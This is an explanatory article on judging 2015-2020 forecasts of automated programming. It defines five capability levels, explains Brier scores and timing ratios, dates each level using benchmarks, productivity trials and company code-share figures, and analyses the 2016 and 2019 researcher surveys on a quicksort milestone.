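# How well experts forecast the timeline of automated programming

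## What is automated programming, and how can a forecast of it be judged?

In automated programming, a machine writes working software from a description of what the software should do. The goal is about as old as artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2020, machine-learning researchers, company leaders, labour economists and users of forecasting websites predicted when it would arrive, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Checking them is awkward because "a machine writes software" could describe either a spreadsheet feature that Microsoft released in 2013 or the disappearance of programming as a job.

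Much of the research on automated programming took place in a field called program synthesis. The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) defines it as the task of automatically finding a program that does what the user intends. The user may express that intention as a logical formula, examples of inputs and outputs, a step-by-step record of a run, a half-written program or ordinary language. The synthesizer then searches the possible programs for one that fits this description.

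Searching for the right program is hard because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In 2017, the best tool for finding shorter versions of an existing routine could search a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine that computes a short fingerprint of a file, would have required searching a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³. It is also hard to specify what the program should do. Writing a complete formula can be as hard as writing the program. Giving an example is easier, but millions of programs turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and most of them fail on other names. Gulwani and colleagues judged the methods of their day "rarely applicable to industrial-size projects".

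In code generation, a model writes source code. It is usually a language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a file or a comment that describes a function, the model continues it one fragment at a time. This procedure doesn't check the result, so somebody has to run the code to find out whether it works.

### From spreadsheet formulas to GPT-3

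The most widely available synthesizer was Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. When a user with a column of nine-digit Social Security numbers retypes the first one with hyphens, Excel offers to fill in the rest. According to Gantenbein's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, the software constructs millions of candidate programs of 10 to 20 lines, ranks them and runs the most likely one on the remaining rows. It can do this because the programs are written in a tiny language that can do little except cut up and rejoin text. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, reported that each round took less than a tenth of a second on average, and that the user had the right program after one to four rounds.

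Around 2015, several groups tried to get neural networks to learn algorithms from data. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on 1,216 step-by-step examples of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, using lists of up to 20 digits. The trained network could sort lists of up to about 60 digits. On longer lists, its passes began to take the wrong number of steps. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained their network, the Neural GPU, on binary addition and multiplication problems with only the answers, without the intermediate steps. Trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, it made no errors in their tests on 2,000-bit numbers. To achieve this, they had to train 729 versions with different settings, and usually only a few of those handled the longest numbers.

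A year later, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) described a version that multiplied 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly and answered 2 × 2 correctly, but could fail when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. These networks produced sorted lists and products rather than code, so there was no faulty line to look up.

*DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) did this in a modest way. Balog and colleagues made up a small language of 34 building blocks, such as "sort", "reverse" and "multiply by four", and gave their system five input-output examples of the program they wanted. A neural network guessed which blocks the program contained, using clues such as whether every output was negative, divisible by four and in descending order. A conventional search then tried the likely blocks first, which made it much faster at finding five-step programs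 among some 10¹⁰ possibilities. The system could handle tasks such as working out the least money needed to buy each of *k* friends a painting from a shop's price list (sort the prices, take the first *k*, add them up). Balog and colleagues compared such tasks to the very simplest problems on programming-contest websites and said that most contest problems remained out of reach.

The line of work that eventually mattered most looked unrelated to programming. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained only to predict the next word of Internet text. The company listed writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as expected uses, but not programming. By May 2020 a team at Microsoft had trained a variant of GPT-2 from scratch on 1.2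 billion lines of source code. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting tool, which could finish the line that a programmer had begun to type.

GPT-3 came out the same month. It had 175 billion parameters and, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. That summer a web developer, Sharif Shameem, got it to produce page layouts from requests like "a button that looks like a watermelon". The games programmer John Carmack, quoted in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, wrote that the discovery that it "can sort of write code" gave him "a slight shiver". *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although OpenAI had not trained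 it for that. But it solved none of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a test set introduced in the same paper.

### Five levels

Asking whether a machine could write code in 2020 is too vague a test for scoring a forecast. The levels below separate five outcomes that forecasters and journalists have described in much the same words.

| Level | What the machine has to do | Example task |
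|---|---|---|
| 1. Short functions | Write a few self-contained lines in an ordinary programming language from a description | Given a list of whole numbers, add up the odd ones that stand in even positions |
| 2. Contest problems | Solve competition problems, where finding the right algorithm is most of the work | From 100,000 daily share prices, find the largest profit from at most two purchases and sales, in under two seconds |
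| 3. Tasks in real codebases | Change a large existing program without breaking it | Find out why an online shop charges tax twice on refunded orders, and repair it |
| 4. Most new code | Write more than half of the code that goes into use | Over one year, supply most of the lines added to a large company's products |
| 5. The whole occupation | Do everything a programmer does, better and more cheaply | Find out what a hospital needs from its appointment system, build it and keep it running for years |

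Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that "AI will write code by 2021". By a generous standard, this was already true, because Flash Fill was writing small programs. The prediction also looks good for short functions, though that depends on how often the machine must succeed. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues presented in 2021, solved the HumanEval problem in the table's top row on about one attempt in six. Across all of HumanEval, it solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The prediction was plainly wrong if it meant that AI would do the whole job of a programmer.

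The higher levels also include work that a benchmark of small problems leaves out. Gulwani and colleagues pointed out that people often do not know the full extent of what they want until they start talking to a programmer or using a synthesizer. A contest problem already specifies what is wanted, but in the hospital example, working that out may be most of the job. "Most new code" is instead hard to measure, because reasonable people will disagree about who wrote a line when a programmer types four characters and a tool completes it.

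Small changes in a question's wording can unintentionally change a forecast by decades. In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

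### Feasible, publicly achieved, widely adopted

A level can also have more than one date. In the 2016 survey's sense, an achievement is feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it in under a year if it chose to. It is publicly achieved when someone shows a working system, and widely adopted when many people use it in ordinary work.

Flash Fill shows how far apart these can be. Early in 2010 its inventor, Sumit Gulwani, described the idea to managers of Microsoft Office, who stopped him halfway through. According to Gantenbein, they told him the feature would be useful but that they did not believe he could build it, because it looked "too much like magic". He had a demonstration ready three weeks later. By the survey's definition, then, the feature was already feasible when the managers doubted he could build it. Gulwani published a working prototype in January 2011,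 and Excel users got the feature with Office 2013, at the end of January 2013. That last date is when the feature became available, and it doesn't show how many people used it or when.

A forecast of "within two years" made in early 2010 would have been right if judged by the prototype but wrong if judged by the product. This gap between capability and use matters most for forecasts about the whole occupation, because machines might be able to do all of a programmer's work well before employers stop hiring programmers. It doesn't affect forecasts about "most new code", which already refer to use.

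### Calibration, the Brier score and the timing ratio

A forecast's quality can be judged by its calibration, which is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If she gives a 70% chance to each of ten events and seven of them happen, she is well calibrated on that set; if four happen, she looks overconfident. But ten events is a small sample. Even if each event has a true chance of 70% and the events are independent, four or fewer will happen about one time in twenty. Events in AI are often not independent, because a single new model can bring about several of them in a month.

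Calibration has another weakness. Somebody who knows that about half of all such events happen, and answers 50% every time, will be well calibrated and of no use to anyone. The Brier score catches this. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster might give 80% to an event that happens, and 60% and 10% to two that don't. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, and their mean is about 0.14. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes score much worse, with a 90% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scoring 0.81.

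The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. The score doesn't adjust for how easy a question is. Anyone who gave a 1% chance to "machines will replace every programmer by 2020" got a nearly perfect 0.0001 without any particular insight. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same or very similar questions.

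Many predictions give a year but no probability. These can be judged by the timing ratio, which is the number of years an event took divided by the number of years predicted. If an event was predicted to take ten years and took five, the ratio is 0.5. If it was predicted to take two years and took six, the ratio is 3. A ratio below 1 means the event came sooner than predicted. Ratios are averaged with the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, so that an event that took half the predicted time (0.5) and another that took twice as long (2) average to 1. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, even though the two errors should cancel out. If an event has not happened yet, its ratio has only a lower bound, which rises until the event occurs. For example, a five-year prediction made in December 2018 and still unfulfilled in December 2026 had a lower bound of 8/5, or 1.6,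 at that point.

A forecast that gives only a date cannot be scored for calibration, because it doesn't state a probability. Suppose a manager said in 2017 that machines would do some task by 2022, and they first did it in 2024. The timing ratio is 7/5, or 1.4. His Brier score is 0.25 if he meant a 50% chance by 2022, in which case a two-year miss is unremarkable, but 0.90 if he meant 95%. He didn't say which he meant, so picking a probability for him would mean scoring a forecast he never made. Conversely, "a 30% chance by 2025" has a Brier score but no timing ratio, because it does not give the year by which the forecaster thought the event would more likely than not have happened. A forecast of the form "a 50% chance within eight years" can have both.

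### Which predictions qualify

A prediction is worth scoring only if it meets four conditions. First, the forecaster made it between 2015 and 2020, recently enough to have seen neural networks working and long enough ago for many of the deadlines to have passed. Second, the original wording and date are available, because retellings tend to omit qualifiers such as "might" and "some kinds of". Third, the prediction gives a year, a deadline or a number of years. Fourth, two people who disagree about AI could still agree on the resolution of the predicted event, meaning a judgement of whether and when it happened.

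"Programming will change beyond recognition" fails the last test, and "soon" fails the one before it. A founder's claim in a 2023 interview that he foresaw everything in 2018 fails the source test, unless someone can find what he said in 2018. Requiring the original statement probably makes the sample bolder than what forecasters as a whole were saying at the time, because people quote and archive striking predictions, while dull ones disappear along with the web pages that carried them.

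## What could AI program, and when?

Forecasters rarely said how well a machine had to program for their prediction to count as fulfilled, so each of the five levels needs two dates. The lenient date is the month when someone first publicly showed a result that a generous reader would accept. The strict date is the month when a system met a much higher standard, such as solving nearly every problem on the first try or finishing a full day's work. If a forecast is right by one date and wrong by the other, it was worded too vaguely to be judged right or wrong overall.

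All these dates are when results became public. Laboratories usually had a working system some months earlier, so each achievement was feasible, in the 2016 survey's sense, somewhat before its date here.

### Short functions

Codex was trained on 54 million public code repositories, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand. Each problem gives the model a function's name and a description of what it should do. Problems have 7.7 tests on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Researchers had often graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on that measure.

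Their own measure, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it for a problem, they generated *n* = 200 programs, counted the *c* programs that passed, and calculated

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*. They then averaged over the problems. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If only 2 of the 200 programs pass, the model scores 1% on that problem with one attempt and 75% with a hundred.

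This is how Codex reached 70.2% on HumanEval with a hundred attempts per problem. Reaching that figure requires tests that identify the right program, which a programmer in the middle of typing usually hasn't written yet. Chen and colleagues measured how much the tests helped, using a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to select from a hundred attempts. When they instead selected the attempt in which the model was most confident, it solved 44.5%.

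Codex also had trouble with instructions that a beginner could follow. Chen and colleagues wrote program descriptions by chaining simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student at the end of an introductory course to solve more problems than Codex did.

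GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code, opened a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, about a week before the paper came out. Copilot ran on a version of Codex and suggested code inside the programmer's editor. GitHub put it on general sale in June 2022, which is why some accounts date its launch a year late.

The lenient date for short functions is July 2021. For the strict date, a reasonable standard is solving nine problems in ten at the first attempt. OpenAI reported HumanEval scores of 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4o in May 2024, so the strict date is May 2024. If the standard were one in two, the strict date would be about March 2023. HumanEval had been on the web for almost three years when GPT-4o came out, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers.

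### Contest problems

Codex performed very poorly on programming contest problems. Chen and colleagues found that on the hardest tier of APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems, it solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and only about 3% with a thousand.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaCode on 2 February 2022, seven months after the Codex paper. For each problem, AlphaCode generated up to about a million programs and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, which was nearly all of them. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on new inputs, to avoid submitting the same idea twice, and submitted at most ten. DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field.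 February 2022 is therefore the date by a lenient standard, which assumes that an average contestant can solve contest problems.

AI did not match the best contestants for another three and a half years. The main advance in that time was the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI entered a specially tuned one in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary-school programmers. Under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points out of 600 and placed in the middle of the field. As with HumanEval, the score depended heavily on the number of attempts allowed. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

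In August 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at that year's IOI under the ordinary limits. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main competition for university teams, followed on 4 September. OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems in the five hours allowed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, and the winning university team solved eleven. The strict date is therefore September 2025, when an AI first outscored every human team at a world championship.

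By a strict standard, AI needed another year to match the best human contestants, because five of them had still beaten it at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the system that closed this gap. It combined a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, trained on 22,000 selected problems, with GenCorrect, a procedure that generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them over several rounds. On the 2025 problems, training raised a small Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291. GenCorrect added slightly more, raising the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

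A larger version attempted the 2026 problems during the olympiad, with the same time, submission and internet limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

### Tasks in real codebases

Most paid programming starts from somebody else's code and a vague complaint, whereas a contest problem comes with a complete statement and no existing code. In October 2023, researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a test of this more typical work built from 2,294 problems that users had reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to change the code to fix the problem. It succeeds if its change passes the tests that the human fix made pass,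 without breaking anything that worked before. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

Some of that failure came from flaws in the test. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the problems. The developers flagged 38% for unclear descriptions and 61% for tests that might reject a correct solution, for example because they required a particular function name that the report never mentioned. OpenAI kept 500 problems and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this set rose quickly, and in December 2024 OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. Two months later Anthropic reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which anyone could use. December 2024 is a reasonable lenient date, because by then a model could fix most of a set of real bugs.

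In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but by then the score had lost much of its meaning. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February, after auditing problems that its models often failed and finding that more than half still had faulty tests. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. SWE-bench Pro, a successor from the company Scale AI, draws on 41 projects, some of them private, and requires larger changes. The best models solved about 23% of its problems in September 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 77.8% seven months later.

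Passing the tests is also easier than satisfying the people who maintain the code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that maintainers of three of the projects had reviewed AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests and would have rejected about half. The tasks are small, too. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could do nine in ten of the Verified problems in under an hour.

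METR's own measure, the time horizon, deals with the problem of size. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success *p* to the time *t* that a person needs:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the odds can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people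 between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Bloom and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth later sped up, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). The second estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities of public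 models were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for error in the measured times humans took on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain. If METR's human testers were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that would shift the date on which models reached any given horizon by about five months.

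Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another complication in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rises steadily. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for extrapolating from the early part of the trend than for estimating when AI will be able to do a full day's work.

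A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be graded by a program. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that someone who knows the project would need less time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, converted from a general index of model ability, and much of the companies' work was research. Still, the conversion alone cannot explain a gap this large.

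The strict date for real codebases is therefore the least certain. The best candidate is February 2026, when Anthropic released the first model whose estimated horizon exceeded an eight-hour working day. Within months, Google and Anthropic were putting large amounts of AI-written code into their own products. A later month would be reasonable if the standard is that maintainers approve most solutions without corrections.

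### Did programmers get faster?

An AI that does well on tests may not help a working programmer. The best evidence of this comes from an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well. It then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had, by about 20%.

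This result was surprising given the benchmarks, since leading models could by then solve most of SWE-bench Verified. But these developers had years of experience with their projects, so they needed little help navigating the code, and they held it to standards that automatic tests don't check. The result applies to similar developers using the tools of early 2025, and is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar projects.

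METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for these ten, with an interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it reported a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have sped up either group.

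The true effect is probably larger, because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Participants who ran several AI agents at once could hardly say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

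METR's next design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI, and its result covers only one task.

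Data from companies help explain how programmers can speed up while their company barely does. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms, comparing early adopters of AI tools with firms that had not yet started using them. AI raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. For AI agents, they traced the difference to code review, where colleagues took longer to check each change, commented more and sent more changes back. The gap may be wide. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) describes an MIT study of 100,000 developers in which the volume of code grew 17-fold but the amount of software grew by only about 30%.

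### Most new code

Google's published figures for the share of its code that AI writes depend heavily on how it is measured. In June 2024 its engineers reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. This was the share accepted from AI suggestions out of all characters either accepted or typed by hand, excluding pasted text. That October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google. His figure covered new code rather than just accepted and typed characters, so the lower number doesn't mean that AI's share had halved since June.

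Pichai's figure then rose to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and to 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), though engineers still approve the code. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported a higher share at Anthropic in June, with Claude writing more than 80% of the new production code merged into the company's codebase. Both companies sell these tools and have an interest in a high number, and neither figure shows how much people instructed the AI or corrected its code before a line was counted as the AI's.

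AI's share of code can rise without people writing less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, people would still be writing 1.6 times the old daily amount. Kwa also explained that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he estimated that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

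The wider industry is behind these two companies, though it is hard to say how far. In a survey by the software company Sonar, people who already used AI at work estimated, on average, that it had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from the 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. In a third survey, for the monitoring company New Relic, two-thirds of 200 American technology managers put their organisation's share between 51% and 75%. EconoTimes pointed out that the surveys asked different people about different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The surveys also rely on people's impressions, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

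Counting the code itself gives a much lower number. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of changes on GitHub. This is a minimum for AI-written code, because it covers only one product and misses any AI-written code that programmers submit under their own names.

The lenient date is autumn 2025, when Google's figure reached half. Strictly, 50% isn't "most", which would move the date to Google's next announcement, in April 2026. The strict date requires more than half of new code across the industry, and no source shows that by December 2026. Surveys put the share at 42% for 2025 and 47% for 2026, so the industry may be very close to half or may have passed it some months earlier, depending on what one counts.

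### The whole occupation

AI can't yet do everything a programmer does. METR explains that even a time horizon of eight hours would not let AI take over whole jobs, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and working toward results that no program can score.

Models are still noticeably weaker at deciding what is worth building. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which requires this kind of judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Anthropic, which has unlimited access to its own models and strong reasons to use them, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That work is broader than programming, so the share for programming alone may be higher. But people still led most of the work at one of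 the companies where AI writes the most code.

This level has no lenient date either, because its definition leaves little room for a loose reading. A machine must do the whole job, so one that does four-fifths of it doesn't qualify. Whether employers need fewer programmers before a machine reaches this level is a separate question.

The table gives the dates against which the predictions are checked.

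| Level | Lenient date | Strict date | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short functions | July 2021: Codex solves 70% of HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem | May 2024: GPT-4o solves 90% at the first attempt | Many attempts, with tests to pick the right one, against a single attempt |
| 2. Contest problems | February 2022: AlphaCode ranks near the middle of the field | September 2025: OpenAI's models outscore every team at the ICPC World Finals | An average contestant against the best |
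| 3. Tasks in real codebases | December 2024: o3 solves 72% of SWE-bench Verified | February 2026, uncertain by about five months: Claude Opus 4.6 passes a time horizon of eight hours | Small repairs against a day's work |
| 4. Most new code | Autumn 2025: AI generates half of Google's new code | Not shown by December 2026; surveys suggest 42–47% | One leading company against the whole industry |
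| 5. The whole occupation | Not reached by December 2026 | Not reached by December 2026 | No difference: the definition demands the entire job |

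## What did machine-learning researchers predict about code in 2016 and 2019?

In surveys in 2016 and 2019, five and two years before Codex, machine-learning researchers estimated when a machine would be able to write a short Python program. The median answer both times was a 50% chance within ten years. The 2016 survey also covered replacing AI researchers, and the 2019 survey covered finding software flaws and winning a hacking contest. The surveys' exact wording and detailed summaries of the answers are public, so the forecasts are unusually easy to check.

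### Who answered

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation didn't say what the survey was about, so people with strong views on the future of AI had no special reason to take part. Every tenth respondent received $250, according to the *2016 ESPAI questions printout* from AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes and covered topics from folding laundry to human extinction, so respondents can't have spent long thinking about Python.

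In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported a second survey, of people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. They contacted 2,652 authors and got 524 responses (20%), of which 296 were usable. Most of the others had skipped the forecasting questions. People answered between 16 September and 13 October 2019, except for some who received a corrected questionnaire in March 2020 because a technical error had left questions out of the first one. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

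Four in five people didn't respond, so either sample could be skewed. The 2016 respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents. The 2019 respondents were also less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. Junior researchers were therefore somewhat over-represented in both years. This probably made little difference, since Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected machines to outperform people at every task. It may matter more that the surveys sampled machine-learning researchers in general rather than those working on program synthesis.

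### How the surveys asked, and how they combined the answers

Both surveys randomly gave some people a fixed-probabilities question and others a fixed-years question. The fixed-years question asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, and the next 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. People generally answer the two kinds of question inconsistently. On jobs, for example, the 2016 respondents always gave later dates when the question fixed the years.

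The surveys showed each person a random selection of milestones, four out of 32 in 2016 and three in 2019, so only 36 people forecast the Python milestone in the first survey and 34 in the second.

To combine three-point answers into one forecast, both teams first fitted a curve to each person's answers, using the gamma distribution:

*F*(*t*) = 1/(Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*) × ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

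*F*(*t*) is the probability that the event happens within *t* years. The shape *k* sets how concentrated the probability is around one period, the scale *θ* stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, and the constant Γ(*k*) makes the total probability 100%. Because the curve always rises towards 100%, it can't represent the forecast of someone who thinks the event may never happen.

The teams combined these curves differently. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probability for each year and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast. Zhang and colleagues took the median *k* and the median *θ* across respondents and drew a single curve from them. They cited evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to extreme answers.

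The second method can produce odd results, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people's gamma curves have shapes of 1, 5 and 10, and scales of 10, 5 and 1 years. The average wait is the shape times the scale, so they expect to wait 10, 25 and 10 years. The median shape and median scale are both 5, so the group's average wait is 25 years, although two of the three people expect only 10. The choice of method determines whether the Python forecast moved closer or further away between the surveys.

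### A machine that writes quicksort

The milestone was to "write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, putting smaller items before it and larger ones after it, then doing the same within each group.

The system had to write code that sorts a list, not just sort one itself. Reed and de Freitas had already shown by 2016 that neural networks could do some sorting. The system would get only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work, including intermediate steps such as 2, 1, 5, 8. From these, it would have to work out the procedure and write it in Python.

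The quicksort task belongs to the lowest of the five levels, short functions. Quicksort is easy in that it is a standard textbook algorithm and takes only a few lines of Python, but inferring it from examples is harder than writing it on request. The question didn't include a required success rate.

The 2019 survey kept this description almost word for word but required that somebody had "achieved and made public" the result, whereas the 2016 survey required only that the milestone be feasible for a top laboratory within a year. Zhang and colleagues made the change to make it easier to tell whether a milestone had been met.

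### Ten years, both times

The first two rows of the table show the median answer to each question. The last two show the date at which the combined forecast reached 50%, calculated for both surveys with each team's method.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 3, 10 and 20 (17 people) | 5, 10 and 15 (11 people) |
| Chance within a given number of years | 50% in 10 years, 79% in 20, 90% in 50 (19 people) | 8% in 1 year, 40% in 5, 70% in 10 (23 people) |
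| Combined forecast, averaging probabilities | September 2024 | August 2027 |
| Combined forecast, using median shape and scale | May 2031 | April 2028 |

In 2016, researchers who had to name a year and researchers who had to give probabilities both put the chance at 50% within ten years. The first group put it at 90% within 20 years, while the second reached 90% only at 50 years.

In 2019 the groups also differed about the next ten years. Those who gave probabilities were, unusually, more optimistic, putting the chance at 70%, against 50% for the other group. One group had 11 people and the other 23, so the difference may well be random.

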